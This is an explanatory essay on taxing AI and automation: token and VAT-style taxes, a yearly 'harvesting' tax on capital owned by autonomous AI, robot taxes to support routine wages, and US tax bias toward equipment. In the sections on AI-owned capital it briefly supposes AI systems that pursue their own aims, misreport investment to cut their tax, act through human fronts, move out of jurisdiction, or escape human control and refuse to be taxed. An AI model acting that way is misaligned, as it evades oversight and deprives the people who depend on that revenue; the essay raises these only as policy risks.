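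The bill taxes AI that businesses buy, so economists' main objection applies to it. Asked about that, Casar replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. This explains why the revenue might arrive when the government needs it, but it doesn't answer the efficiency objection. The low rate is a better defense. If harm grows with the square of the rate, a 3 percent tax does about a hundredth of the harm of a 30 percent tax, although the tax would do more harm as it accumulates along supply chains.

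The trigger looks weaker. It uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which counts job seekers plus people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. A recession that had nothing to do with AI would raise the tax rate. If AI lowered wages while nearly everyone kept a job, the tax rate wouldn't change. It could even fall back if enough people stopped wanting jobs, because U-4 would no longer count them.

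Gordon and Patel doubt that any tax aimed specifically at AI would achieve much. In Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, they warn that such a tax would slow adoption and might not raise enough to help with the national debt. They would rather reform the taxation of capital in general. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF also opposes taxing the use of AI but accepts that governments may need to rethink taxes on profits, consumption and digital services.

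### Collecting the tax through cloud companies

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on final use only. Most AI companies run their models on someone else's servers, so cloud companies could check the reported token counts against their own logs. If the logs were inconclusive, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin et al. concede that only these inspections, the most intrusive step, would work today.

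Much of the difficulty comes from counting tokens. A company could overcharge its customers and underreport to the tax office, or secretly answer with a cheaper model. Some models also generate long chains of reasoning that nobody outside the company sees. But a percentage tax depends on what customers paid, which tax inspectors can check against bank records as they do for any other business. Elaborate audits would mainly be needed for a fixed fee per token, or for AI use that no one pays for. Cloud companies would also have a conflict of interest as inspectors, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services themselves. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that provides both cloud computing and AI services, but that company would then be checking its own numbers.

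The same confusion affects their argument against a tax on computing operations. They say that if engineers halve the computation behind 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation halves while a token tax stays constant. That is true of a fixed fee per token, but revenue from the percentage tax they propose would also fall if competition led providers to pass the savings on to customers.

Open models are harder to tax because a company that runs one on its own machines buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, along with hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Casar's bill would charge a company that deploys an open model if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That would be hard to prove against a new company that never hired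 the workers. If businesses were exempt, the problem would nearly disappear, because the only untaxed users would be people running models at home, who have already paid sales tax on the computer.

Charging the tax where the customer lives would let a country with no AI companies collect revenue from foreign ones, though its own residents would probably bear most of the cost. Other countries might also retaliate. When European countries adopted digital services taxes, which fell mostly on large American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law. A VAT that charges domestic and foreign providers the same rate would give the United States less reason to object, and governments could apply it to AI subscriptions without first agreeing on how to define a token.

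## Taxing wealth that is reinvested and never consumed

A VAT on AI subscriptions, like any consumption tax, collects money only when people buy something. Suppose someone owns $100 billion of AI capital, earns 20 percent a year on it, and spends $50 million a year on goods. A 100 percent consumption tax raises $50 million from this person, or a quarter of one percent of their $20 billion income. A 900 percent tax raises $450 million, still only about 2 percent. The owner reinvests the rest of the income in more data centers.

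A consumption tax works as a levy on existing wealth only because, as Trammell and Patel put it, "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed." Owners who never spend their wealth avoid the levy, and they end up with most of the capital. If an owner with 1 percent of all capital reinvests all of a 20 percent annual return while everyone else spends half of their returns, that owner has more than everyone else combined after 53 years.

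The owner might also be an AI system. Growiec and colleagues describe companies that hand decisions to AI to gain market share, AI systems with legal personhood, and AI systems that act through human fronts. Irwin and colleagues present their token tax as a tool for the earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers.

Countries that import AI could face a similar problem much sooner. Growiec and colleagues note that for a country's residents, it makes no difference whether autonomous AI or foreign shareholders receive the income. Neither pays local VAT on it. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the foreign owner of the AI models uses its untaxed profits to buy British companies and ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. A levy on AI revenue limits that share to roughly half, and a withholding tax on profits leaving the country limits it to 40 percent.

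### How much to take each year

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing reinvested wealth to harvesting a growing tree. In their model, one AI entity owns all the capital, and people live on what the government takes from it.

Suppose $100 of capital becomes $125 by the end of the year, counting the original capital that survives. The AI spends 4 percent of that, or $5, on purposes of its own, which the government can't tax and which do people no good. The government takes a share τ of the remaining $120, and the rest is next year's capital. If G is the growth factor before tax, 1.2 in this example, then

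people's consumption = τ × G × this year's capital

next year's capital = (1−τ) × G × this year's capital

A higher τ gives people more now but leaves less to tax in every later year.

The model compares years using β, the weight people give next year relative to this one. With β at 0.96, next year counts 96 percent as much as this year, and the year after counts 92 percent. The model also assumes that a 1 percent rise in consumption benefits people equally whether they are rich or poor, so the government can add up percentage gains and losses across years.

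Now raise the tax rate by a small amount Δ. People's consumption goes up by a fraction Δ/τ in every year. But the capital grows more slowly by a fraction Δ/(1−τ) each year, and that loss accumulates, so by year t it has reached t × Δ/(1−τ). Since later years count for less, the average year in this calculation is β/(1−β) years away, which is 24 years when β is 0.96. At the best rate, the gain equals the average loss:

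1/τ = β/(1−β) × 1/(1−τ)

The solution is

τ = 1−β

or 4 percent. A 5 percent rate would give people a quarter more at the start, but they would fall behind after 21 years and never catch up. A 3 percent rate would give them a quarter less, and it would take 28 years to overtake the 4 percent rate.

The AI's productivity doesn't affect this result, because faster growth raises the harvest by the same percentage at every tax rate. The share that the AI spends on its own goals doesn't affect it either. The government also doesn't need to bind itself to the policy. If it reconsidered after ten years, it would choose 4 percent again, since the calculation is the same from any starting year.

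The rate depends heavily on β, which is partly an ethical choice. If β is 0.99, the tax is 1 percent. If the government gave every future year equal weight (β = 1), the rate would be zero and people would postpone consumption forever.

### What the 4 percent applies to

Korinek and Lockwood call this a capital income tax, but the base includes the capital itself, so in practice it resembles a yearly wealth tax. The government takes 4 percent of $120, or $4.80, which is 24 percent of the $20 by which the capital grew. A 4 percent tax on the AI's income alone would collect only 80 cents. After the tax, the capital still grows by 15.2 percent a year, and so does people's consumption, which reaches about $81 a year after 20 years.

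Korinek and Lockwood also work out the rate for people who are less willing to accept low consumption now in exchange for high consumption later. If σ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures that willingness, the best rate is

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1)

This rate equals 1−β when σ is one. When σ is 0.5, which the paper treats as a standard value, the rate in the example rises to about 11 percent. People in a fast-growing economy will be much richer in 20 years, so an extra dollar will do them little good then, and the government should take more now. At the higher rate, people get $12.70 in the first year instead of the $4.80 they would get at 4 percent, but their consumption grows by only 7 percent a year, and after 14 years they get less than they would at the lower rate.

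The table applies both versions to different returns, measured after the AI's own spending.

| Yearly return on capital | Share of that return a 4% tax takes | Best tax rate if σ is 0.5 | Share of the return that tax takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 104% | 3.9% | 102% |
| 10% | 44% | 6.6% | 72% |
| 20% | 24% | 10.6% | 63% |
| 100% | 8% | 30.7% | 61% |

If AI capital doubled every year, the government would take 8 percent of the AI's income under one assumption about human preferences and 61 percent under the other. Because σ is probably below one, the 4 percent figure is likely too low for an economy growing fast enough to need this tax.

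### Where the model could fail

The tax in the model applies only to what remains after the AI's own spending, and the model assumes that officials can tell that spending from investment. If the AI could misreport $40 of investment as its own spending, revenue would fall from $4.80 to $3.20.

Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies could manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the rental price of hardware. They also expect nearly all income to go to hardware, so a tax on AI services would eventually raise almost nothing. They discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for governments to cap the production of computing hardware and robots and auction permits to build them. A charge due before construction is harder to evade, especially if the hardware has to stay in monitored zones. To raise the same $4.80, the permits would have to cost about 32 cents for every dollar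 added to the capital stock.

The best rate of 4 percent assumes the government can tax this capital forever. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that the AI would permanently stop paying or move out of reach, the future would count for less, and the best rate would rise to about 9 percent. That holds only if the tax doesn't affect the risk. If a higher rate made departure more likely, the government would have to keep the rate lower. Trammell and Patel expect new technology to let capital operate in international waters and in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

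In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the AI spends the same share of output whatever the tax. The tax reduces both the AI's reward for waiting and its wealth, and these two effects on saving cancel out. Straub and Werning find the same 1−β rate in Judd's model of workers and capitalists when capitalists save any fixed fraction of their wealth.

When saving does respond to future taxes, the best policy changes over time. In Straub and Werning's simulations, which use a β of 0.95, the tax approaches 5 percent within 20 to 30 years whether the capitalists' elasticity is slightly above or below one. It then moves slowly toward zero if the elasticity is above one, or toward 85 percent if it is below one, which takes about 200 years when the elasticity is 0.8. The simple rule therefore seems a fair guide for a generation, at least in that economy, where the return on capital falls as capital accumulates.

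The model gives the AI entity's welfare no weight. For a human owner who already has everything money can buy, this nearly follows from the assumptions, since another dollar does that person almost no good. For an AI system, it is a separate claim that the system's aims don't matter morally. Giving owners some weight lowers the tax. In Judd's economy with fixed saving rates, the long-run rate falls from 4 percent to about 2 percent if society values a dollar in owners' hands half as much as a dollar in workers' hands.

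The tax should also be lower if the owner's spending helps other people, for example by funding medical research. Korinek and Lockwood mention that owners might spend their money on biotechnology to enhance themselves. That would be human consumption, which an ordinary consumption tax could cover.

The model has a single representative person who receives all the revenue. Wasting a third of the revenue every year would cut that person's consumption by a third at any tax rate, so waste doesn't change the best rate. A government that could run the AI itself would do better than one that taxed it. Korinek and Lockwood say a nonprofit AI that served people should spend nothing on its own aims and pay out 1−β of its resources each year. In the example, it would pay people $5 in the first year, slightly more than the tax would. But its capital would grow by 20 percent a year instead of 15.2 percent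 under the tax, so after 20 years people would be getting $192 a year instead of $81.

### Would the AI let itself be taxed?

The economist Matthew Weinzierl, who reviewed a draft of the paper, doubted that a government could still collect taxes in the situation the model describes. Weinzierl asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let anyone tax them, and writes of that case, "I can't shake the feeling that taxation will not really be meaningful." Growiec and colleagues agree about the extreme version. If AI respects human property rights, people and AI systems could both accumulate capital, with the human share shrinking toward zero. If it doesn't, AI sets human incomes as it likes and redistributive policy is irrelevant.

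This objection is hard to answer within the model because the government can set any tax rate from 0 to 100 percent and the AI has no way to resist. The harvesting result is most useful where people still control the law but a few owners, or companies run by AI, reinvest almost everything.

Weinzierl is much less worried about that case, because capital taxes make the economic system more legitimate, which would matter even more once AI had made its owners so rich. The review ties this to Weinzierl's 2018 work on benefit-based taxation, the idea that people should pay tax according to what they gain from living under a government. The owner of $100 billion in data centers depends on courts, police and a power grid to keep them, so on this view the tax is partly a price for those services. Korinek and Lockwood instead derive their rate from how impatient people are, which is unrelated to what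 owners gain from the state. The benefit principle would work poorly, though, for an AI system that guarded its own sites and generated its own power. Such a system would gain little from a human government, so the principle would justify only a very low tax on it, even though people would need the revenue most at that point.

Weinzierl also thinks Korinek and Lockwood worry too much about the tax base, since consumption taxes are already common. Weinzierl sees the displacement of workers as the bigger problem, doubts that equal cash payments would solve it, and suggests subsidizing work instead, including meaningful tasks that are now unpaid. Weinzierl also suggests investing public money in fields such as space. Korinek and Lockwood respond in a footnote that people are better off choosing freely whether to work, unless their work benefits others or they underestimate its benefits to themselves.

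### What a corporate tax would have to change

Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the harvesting tax out of the corporate income tax, which already falls on legal entities rather than people. The corporate tax would have to change, because a US company that earns $20 and spends it all on new servers can deduct the full cost immediately and owe nothing. That deduction exempts the normal return on investment, which the harvesting tax has to cover.

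The government would have to let AI-run companies deduct only the actual wear on their equipment, and stop them from deducting interest, since an AI that controlled two companies could have one lend to the other. Then the present American rate of 21 percent would raise $4.20 from a $20 return, close to the $4.80 harvest. That rate is therefore about right for a 20 percent return if σ is one, but it would need to be three times as high if σ is 0.5. A fixed income tax rate would also stop being the best rate when returns changed, because the 4 percent harvest takes 44 percent of a 10 percent return and only 8 percent of a 100 percent return. A tax on the capital itself would avoid this when σ is one, but it has the valuation problem of any wealth tax. Korinek and Lockwood would add windfall taxes on returns above a set threshold, since these probably include rents.

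Applying these rules to every company would discourage the ordinary saving that the exemption protects, so the government would need a legal test for which companies count as AI entities. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI development and tax only robots that autonomous AI owns, but they don't say how officials would tell who really owns a robot. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), the legal scholar Oberson considers it unworkable to tax AI systems themselves and thinks the taxpayer has to be an identifiable person or company. If an AI system acted through a human front, the tax office could still tax that person.

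## Taxing automation to support wages

A tax on reinvested AI wealth supports people after most wages are gone. While people still have jobs, a tax on machines can raise their pay, because an employer who must pay more for a robot will pay more for a person who does the same work. An automation tax is any tax on installing or using machines or software that replace workers, and a robot tax is one kind. For decades, the standard advice in public finance has been against automation taxes.

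### The case for leaving machines untaxed

The advice against taxing machines comes from the production efficiency theorem, Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 result that governments should not tax business inputs, even if all their other taxes discourage something useful. People care about the prices they pay and the wages they take home, and the government can set both by taxing final purchases and pay. It can therefore give everyone the same prices and take-home wages as a tax on machines would, while firms still produce as cheaply as they can. Output is then higher, and the government can distribute the difference.

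In the earlier example, a tax on AI led a law firm to hire a person to draft a contract. If the aim was to help that person, the government could have left the AI untaxed and topped up the person's pay, and there would have been $5 more to share.

This reasoning holds only if the government has enough separate tax rates to influence every relative price, including the relative pay of different kinds of workers. Real governments don't have that many. Software may be taking over a bookkeeper's work while helping a designer, but if both earn $50,000 a year, they owe the same income tax.

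### What a robot tax can do that an income tax can't

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, divide workers into two groups, routine and non-routine. Robots can do the tasks of routine workers, and they make non-routine workers more productive. "Robots" here means any machine or software that does both. They assume the tax office can see what each person earns, but not which group they are in or how many hours they work.

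Suppose a routine worker earns $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour, and a non-routine worker earns $40 an hour. To help routine workers, the government pays a supplement to anyone who earns $800 a week. The non-routine worker can also collect it by working only 20 hours. If the supplement is large enough to make that attractive, the government loses the taxes it needs to fund the supplement. This limits how much it can give routine workers.

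A robot tax reduces the temptation by changing what the two groups earn per hour. In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = A × (X + R)^(1−α) × N^α

where X is the number of robots, R is routine work and N is non-routine work. Robots and routine workers simply add together, so as long as firms use both, the routine wage equals the cost of a robot, tax included:

routine wage = (1+τ) × p

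where p is what it costs to make a robot that does an hour's work and τ is the robot tax. The non-routine wage is proportional to

((1+τ) × p)^(−(1−α)/α)

Guerreiro and colleagues set α at 0.48 to match American wages. A 5 percent robot tax then raises the routine wage by 5 percent, to $21, and lowers the non-routine wage by about 5 percent, to $38. The routine worker earns $840 a week, and the non-routine worker would need to work 22 hours to match that, up from 20 before the tax. This makes pretending to be a routine worker less attractive, so the government can afford a bigger supplement.

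The tax wastes some output because it leads firms to use too few robots, but the loss is very small at low rates. With hours of work held fixed, the model's formula gives a loss of 0.01 percent of non-routine workers' pay for a 1 percent tax, 0.26 percent for a 5 percent tax and 0.93 percent for a 10 percent tax. The benefit from a narrower wage gap grows roughly in proportion to the tax, while the loss grows with the square of the tax, so the best rate is above zero but unlikely to be high.

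The case for a robot tax depends on the tax changing relative wages. If one worker does the same job twice as fast as another, the first will earn twice as much whatever robots cost, so a robot tax can't narrow the gap. Atkinson and Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production should stay efficient in that case. Hisahiro Naito, building on work by Stiglitz, showed in 1999 that this result can fail when workers do different jobs.

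### A tax for one generation

Young people can respond to low routine wages by training for other work, so the full model of Guerreiro and colleagues follows generations over time. Each person chooses routine or non-routine skills before starting work, and acquiring skills is harder for some people than for others. Everyone then works for four decades and retires without changing occupation. Robots get steadily cheaper. In the simple version of the model, with no change in the tax system, each 10 percent fall in the cost of robots cuts the routine wage by 10 percent and raises the non-routine wage by about 12 percent.

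A robot tax has the same effect as in the example above for workers who have already chosen an occupation, but generous support for routine workers discourages young people from training for non-routine work. The best policy gives the young little direct help, so that more of them choose non-routine work, which removes the reason for a robot tax. The tax lasts only until the older generations retire.

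In the best-known version, which Guerreiro and colleagues summarized in a VoxEU column, the optimal tax on robots is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. A December 2020 revision lowers these rates and adds a scenario in which robot costs fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015.

| Version | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Later |
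|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 draft | 7% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| December 2020 revision, starting in 2018 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Same, with costs falling as fast as computer prices | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same as the second row, but starting in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0% |

The revision estimates that the American tax system already taxed robots at about 1.8 percent after the 2017 tax cut, so a 5.1 percent rate would raise the tax by only about three percentage points.

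The gains from a robot tax are small on average and uneven. Compared with an equally well-designed income tax alone, the robot tax is worth 0.21 percent of consumption, or about $125 a year to someone who spends $60,000. Routine workers already in the labor force gain up to 2.2 percent, while non-routine workers of the same age lose about as much.

Much of this plan's effect comes from training. In the first decade, 88 percent of new workers choose non-routine skills, compared with 71 percent under the present tax system. If workers couldn't choose their skills, the automation tax would be higher and would approach zero only gradually.

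The plan is also hard to stick to. Routine workers in 2050 will be too old to retrain, and a government starting fresh would want to tax robots again to help them. But if young people expect that, fewer will train for non-routine work. One-time levies on wealth have the same weakness.

### Working from measured wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most of these modeling choices. They show that the formula for the best robot tax depends on a few quantities that economists can estimate, above all how much robots widen wage gaps. The formula doesn't depend on which tasks robots take over, or how.

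Imagine that firms install a few more robots, and that the government adjusts the income tax so that people at every level end up exactly as well off as before. The robots have widened pay gaps, which makes it easier for better-paid people to earn a lower-paid person's income in fewer hours. Keeping everyone equally well off then means an income tax under which people work less, so the government loses revenue. The robot tax charges the buyer for that loss. At each level of pay, the contribution to the tax rate is the product of

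- the income tax rate on an extra dollar of pay
- total pay divided by total spending on robots
- a term for how strongly people's working hours respond
- the percentage by which 1 percent more robots widens pay gaps

and the optimal rate adds these up across the wage distribution.

To measure how robots affect wages, Costinot and Werning used estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. According to Dizikes's *Should we tax robots?* (2022), one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent, with different effects at different levels of pay. On average, 10 percent more robots widened the pay gap between neighboring tenths of the wage distribution by about 0.05 percent. This effect is tiny, but pay was 245 times as large as spending on robots, so the effect on pay per robot is noticeable.

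Dizikes, reporting for MIT on the published paper, gives an optimal tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The April 2022 manuscript has a baseline of 4.28 percent and a range of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The top figure assumes that a pay rise leaves people's hours unchanged because feeling richer offsets the incentive to work more, which raises the working-hours term from one third to one half. Across both ranges, the tax on a $100,000 robot would be about $1,000 to $6,400.

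These rates apply if the government also sets its income tax well. If it is stuck with a flat 27 percent income tax, the best tax on machines in a simplified version of the model ranges from an 11 percent subsidy, if society doesn't care about inequality, to a 126 percent tax, if it cares only about the poorest. But Costinot and Werning find that the gains from taxing machines are tiny compared with the gains from fixing the income tax, so even a steep robot tax would do little to make up for Congress never raising taxes on high earners.

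They also show that, in the same simplified economy, the best tax rate on machines falls as machines improve, even though inequality rises. As machines get cheaper, relative wages respond less to machine prices, and firms' purchases of machines respond more. Spending on machines also grows, which spreads the lost revenue over more of them. Costinot told Dizikes that in an economy already full of robots, an extra one "matters less and less for inequality."

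Chinese imports widened American pay gaps about as much as robots did, but Americans spent roughly nine times as much on the imports, so the optimal tariff comes out at 0.07 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. American wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year. If firms spent $400 billion a year on AI, and AI widened pay gaps as much as industrial robots did, the formula's result would fall from 4.28 percent to about 0.6 percent. This is only an illustration, because AI may affect wages quite differently, but it suggests that a technology can seriously harm some workers and still not justify a high tax if firms spend a great deal on it.

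### Disagreement about the long run

Models built on the same idea reach different conclusions about how the tax changes over time. In a 2014 study, Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici modeled an economy in which low-skill and high-skill workers live forever and never change type. Equipment helps high-skill workers more, so the government taxes it, and the rate rises over time instead of falling. The difference comes mostly from two things missing from their model, training and technical progress. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that with technical progress, the workers who lose out would eventually stop working, and the equipment tax would then fall to zero in this model too.

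*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) finds that the best policy is to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper. Its model has routine, non-routine manual and non-routine cognitive workers. This division presumably explains the subsidy, because protecting routine workers from robots can narrow the wage gap between them and cognitive workers but widen the gap between them and manual workers. The 2018 version found a positive tax that became negligible as robot prices fell. The change of sign matters less than it seems, because in the 2023 paper the gain from taxing robots differently from other equipment is close to zero, and most of what a reform can achieve comes from adjusting the income tax.

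AI complicates things further because it may threaten better-paid workers first. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, extend Slavík and Yazici's model to cognitive and manual workers, and to two kinds of capital. In their model, ordinary machines raise cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and AI lowers it. While cognitive workers earn more, AI reduces the pay gap, which the government also wants to do, so the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax ordinary machines. Once AI has pushed cognitive pay low enough, the best policy is instead to tax AI and subsidize manual work. A universal basic income doesn't change either result.

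Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, but nobody in their equations can change type. The reversal comes when manual workers have become the better-paid group and might cut their hours to claim support meant for cognitive workers. The note gives the direction of the tax but not its size, so it is at most a guide to timing. Still, it weakens the case for taxing AI now to protect office workers, because by its reasoning a tax to narrow pay gaps comes too early as long as office workers are the better-paid group.

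### When few wages are left

A robot tax raises the routine wage by a percentage of the robot's cost, so the increase shrinks as robots get cheaper. The table assumes that the routine wage equals the cost of a robot, including the tax.

| Cost of a robot that does an hour's work | Wage with a 5% tax | Gain for a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $21 | $40 |
| $2 | $2.10 | $4 |
| $0.20 | $0.21 | $0.40 |

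Restoring the $20 wage when robots cost $2 would require a 900 percent tax on robots. Firms would then use only as many robots as they did when robots cost $20, and the economy would lose most of the benefit of the cheaper ones. In the model, the optimal tax is zero once firms have automated every routine task, because the tax would still reduce output and there would be no routine workers left for it to help.

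In the fast-progress scenario of the December 2020 revision, the tax starts slightly higher, at 5.7 percent, and is nearly gone in the second decade because routine workers are working much less by then. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, which is faster than in that scenario, although performance on a benchmark isn't the same as an hour of somebody's job.

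Even then, workers receive all the income left after paying for robots, because firms sell robots at cost and nobody earns a return from owning them. Non-routine workers always get 48 percent of gross output, and "full automation" here means that everyone has become a non-routine worker, such as an engineer. The model is therefore very different from an economy where capital earns most of the income.

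Transformative AI would do the engineering too. If AI can do anyone's work, each person's wage is tied to the price of the same output from AI, as in the bookkeeper example earlier. A tax on AI would then raise all wages by the same percentage. But Costinot and Werning's formula gives a tax of zero when machines affect all wages in proportion, because relative wages stay the same. This argument for the tax therefore fails even while people still earn wages.

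Taxing AI is an inefficient way to raise all wages at the expense of owners, as the earlier example of an economy with AI capital and buildings shows. For every $100 of original output, a 20 percent tax on AI's earnings raised wages by $1.60 and brought the government $6.90, but it cost the owners of buildings $12. The government could have paid for both gains by taking $8.50 directly from those owners, without driving away any AI capital. The production efficiency theorem applies here. It failed earlier only because the government couldn't tell one kind of worker from another, whereas it can see who owns a building.

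The formula also gives a lower optimal tax rate if some pay gaps survive. If wages were 10 percent of income and spending on machines were 90 percent, pay would be about a ninth of machine spending instead of 245 times as much. If nothing else changed, the optimal rate would drop from 4.28 percent to 0.002 percent. For the rate to stay at 4.28 percent, a 1 percent increase in machines would have to widen pay gaps by about 11 percent, compared with 0.005 percent for robots.

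The argument for taxing automation is strongest during the transition, when many people still compete with machines in jobs they can't leave and others earn more because of the same machines. How long that lasts depends on whether displaced workers can find other kinds of work. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, young people move into non-routine work within a generation. If AI takes over those jobs too, the version of the model in which people can't choose their skills is the better guide, and a modest tax would remain useful for as long as the workers who can't switch jobs kept working.

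### Gates's argument is mostly about revenue

Bill Gates called for a robot tax in 2017, and in August 2026 he called for taxing both robots and AI tokens. According to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens to deter businesses*, Gates argues that if fewer people work, governments will collect less income tax while more people need retraining and benefits, so governments will need another source of revenue. He also argues that the tax code favors machines, because employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot immediately. This second argument is a reason to remove a bias in the tax code rather than to support wages.

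None of the models above taxes automation to replace lost revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues say there is no loss to replace, because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue. Their argument is limited because all income in the model goes to workers, whom the income tax reaches. If income moves to owners instead, revenue can fall substantially as a share of the economy, and Gates is right to expect a gap.

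A robot tax at the rates in these models would replace little of the revenue from payroll taxes. If American firms spent the same share of the wage bill on robots as they did in 2007, a 5.1 percent tax would raise about $2.7 billion a year, against $1,748 billion from payroll taxes. A tax on all AI and machinery would raise far more, but it would be a general tax on capital, so the arguments about saving and growth would apply to it.

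Bill Gates wants a robot tax to slow the move away from human labor and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. These aims conflict because firms pay no tax on robots they decide not to buy, so the better the tax protects jobs, the less money it raises for people who lose them.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, dismissed the idea in 2017 as "protectionism against progress." Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, objected that robots sometimes help workers, so taxing robots could reduce hiring and wage growth. Gates answers that critics overlook the value of work to people and to society, and that a richer economy can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed." At the low rates in these models, the tax would cause little inefficiency but would also save few jobs. Dizikes reports that South Korea has reduced its incentives for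 firms to install robots, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but didn't adopt one.

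## Taxing automation to correct market failures and tax bias

Gates's complaint that the tax code favors machines suggests another reason for an automation tax. If firms automate more than is good for the economy as a whole, a tax that slowed automation could leave people better off on average. Economists who think firms do this blame either the tax code, for making people expensive relative to machines, or losses that layoffs cause but employers don't bear.

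### How lightly the US taxes equipment

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the effective tax rate on labor is 25.5 percent. They estimate that the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax cut. About half of the decline came from laws that let firms deduct their purchases sooner.

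The effective tax rate on a machine is the share of its required pre-tax return that goes to taxes. If the machine must earn 5 percent for investors to keep 4, the rate is 20 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated this rate for corporations and other businesses, and for machines bought with shareholders' money or with loans, and averaged the results. Deducting a machine's full cost immediately removes the corporate tax on the normal return, as a cash-flow tax does, and leaves only the shareholders' taxes. If interest is also deductible, the effective tax falls slightly below zero at the average rates they report for 2018.

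The estimated tax rate on labor combines the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for earners below the top 5 percent. It also includes part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at about 65 cents on the dollar. Adding the public support people lose when they find a job would raise the rate to 33.5 percent.

A firm can gain from automating a job even when the worker and the government lose more than the firm saves. Suppose a person does a job for $100 and a machine could do it for $99. The person keeps $74.50 after tax but would accept about $63, because people who lose a job typically earn some 15 percent less afterward. If the firm buys the machine and the person stops working, the firm gains $1, the government loses $25.50 and the worker is about $11 worse off. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts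 Workers* objects that people can do other productive things when a machine takes over their task. If the person quickly found an equally good job, nearly all of this loss would disappear.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent, but the welfare gain would equal only a 0.38 percent rise in consumption.

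### Equal treatment or subsidy?

Firms could deduct the full cost of equipment immediately from 2018 to 2022. The share they could deduct immediately then began to fall and was due to reach zero in 2027, but the 2025 tax law restored full immediate deduction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), and made it permanent. CBO (2026) identifies this as the main reason the law lowers the return that new investments must earn. CBO estimated in 2026 that new investments earning only the normal return are taxed at around 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for nonresidential structures, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026).

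Michel argues that none of this is a subsidy. A firm deducts wages in the year it pays them, and immediate deduction gives machines the same treatment. At a 21 percent tax rate, $50,000 spent on either one cuts the firm's tax bill by $10,500. The only remaining difference for the firm is the employer's payroll tax, and workers bear most of that through lower pay. Michel also thinks the 5 percent figure comes mostly from ignoring timing, since early deductions postpone tax rather than cancel it.

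Michel is right that the corporate tax no longer favors equipment over wages, but the timing objection is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues discount future deductions to their present value, and CBO's 6 percent is close to their figure. It also matters little that workers bear the payroll tax, because the harm in the $100 example comes from the gap between what the firm pays and what the worker would accept, whoever sends the money to the government.

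Michel also compares total tax burdens, and by that measure capital looks far from undertaxed. Michel cites average effective rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s, against an average federal rate of 17 percent on labor. These averages are higher than the rate on an additional investment partly because they include rent, which an immediate deduction doesn't shelter. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the top fifth of households face a rate of about 28 percent on income from existing assets and returns above normal. Whether a firm buys one more machine depends on the lower rate, because that machine earns little more than the normal return. The dispute over bias is therefore mostly the older dispute over whether to tax the normal return. Michel would exempt it entirely, viewing a tax on it as a second tax on saved wages. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax it because they estimate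 that the supply of capital responds only moderately to taxes, with an elasticity of 0.65.

### Ending a tax break or adding a tax

Ending immediate deduction would raise the cost of all equipment, including equipment that replaces no workers, such as tractors and hospital scanners. An automation tax would apply only where a machine takes over work that people still do fairly well. Acemoglu and colleagues find that such a tax helps only when the government won't or can't set the broad taxes on labor and capital correctly.

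In that case, they estimate that the best automation tax is 10.15 percent, with other taxes unchanged. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 percent, and employment would rise by 1.14 percent. The results are better still if the government also cuts the general tax on capital from 10 to 8.4 percent and sets the automation tax at 12.9 percent. Firms would then buy more machines for the work machines do best and fewer for other work. But officials would have to tell these two kinds of machines apart, which is far harder than repealing a deduction.

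Neither change would raise much revenue. Congress's tax staff estimated that permanent immediate deduction costs about $363 billion over ten years, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. That is less than 1 percent of federal revenue, and firms would pay part of it later anyway.

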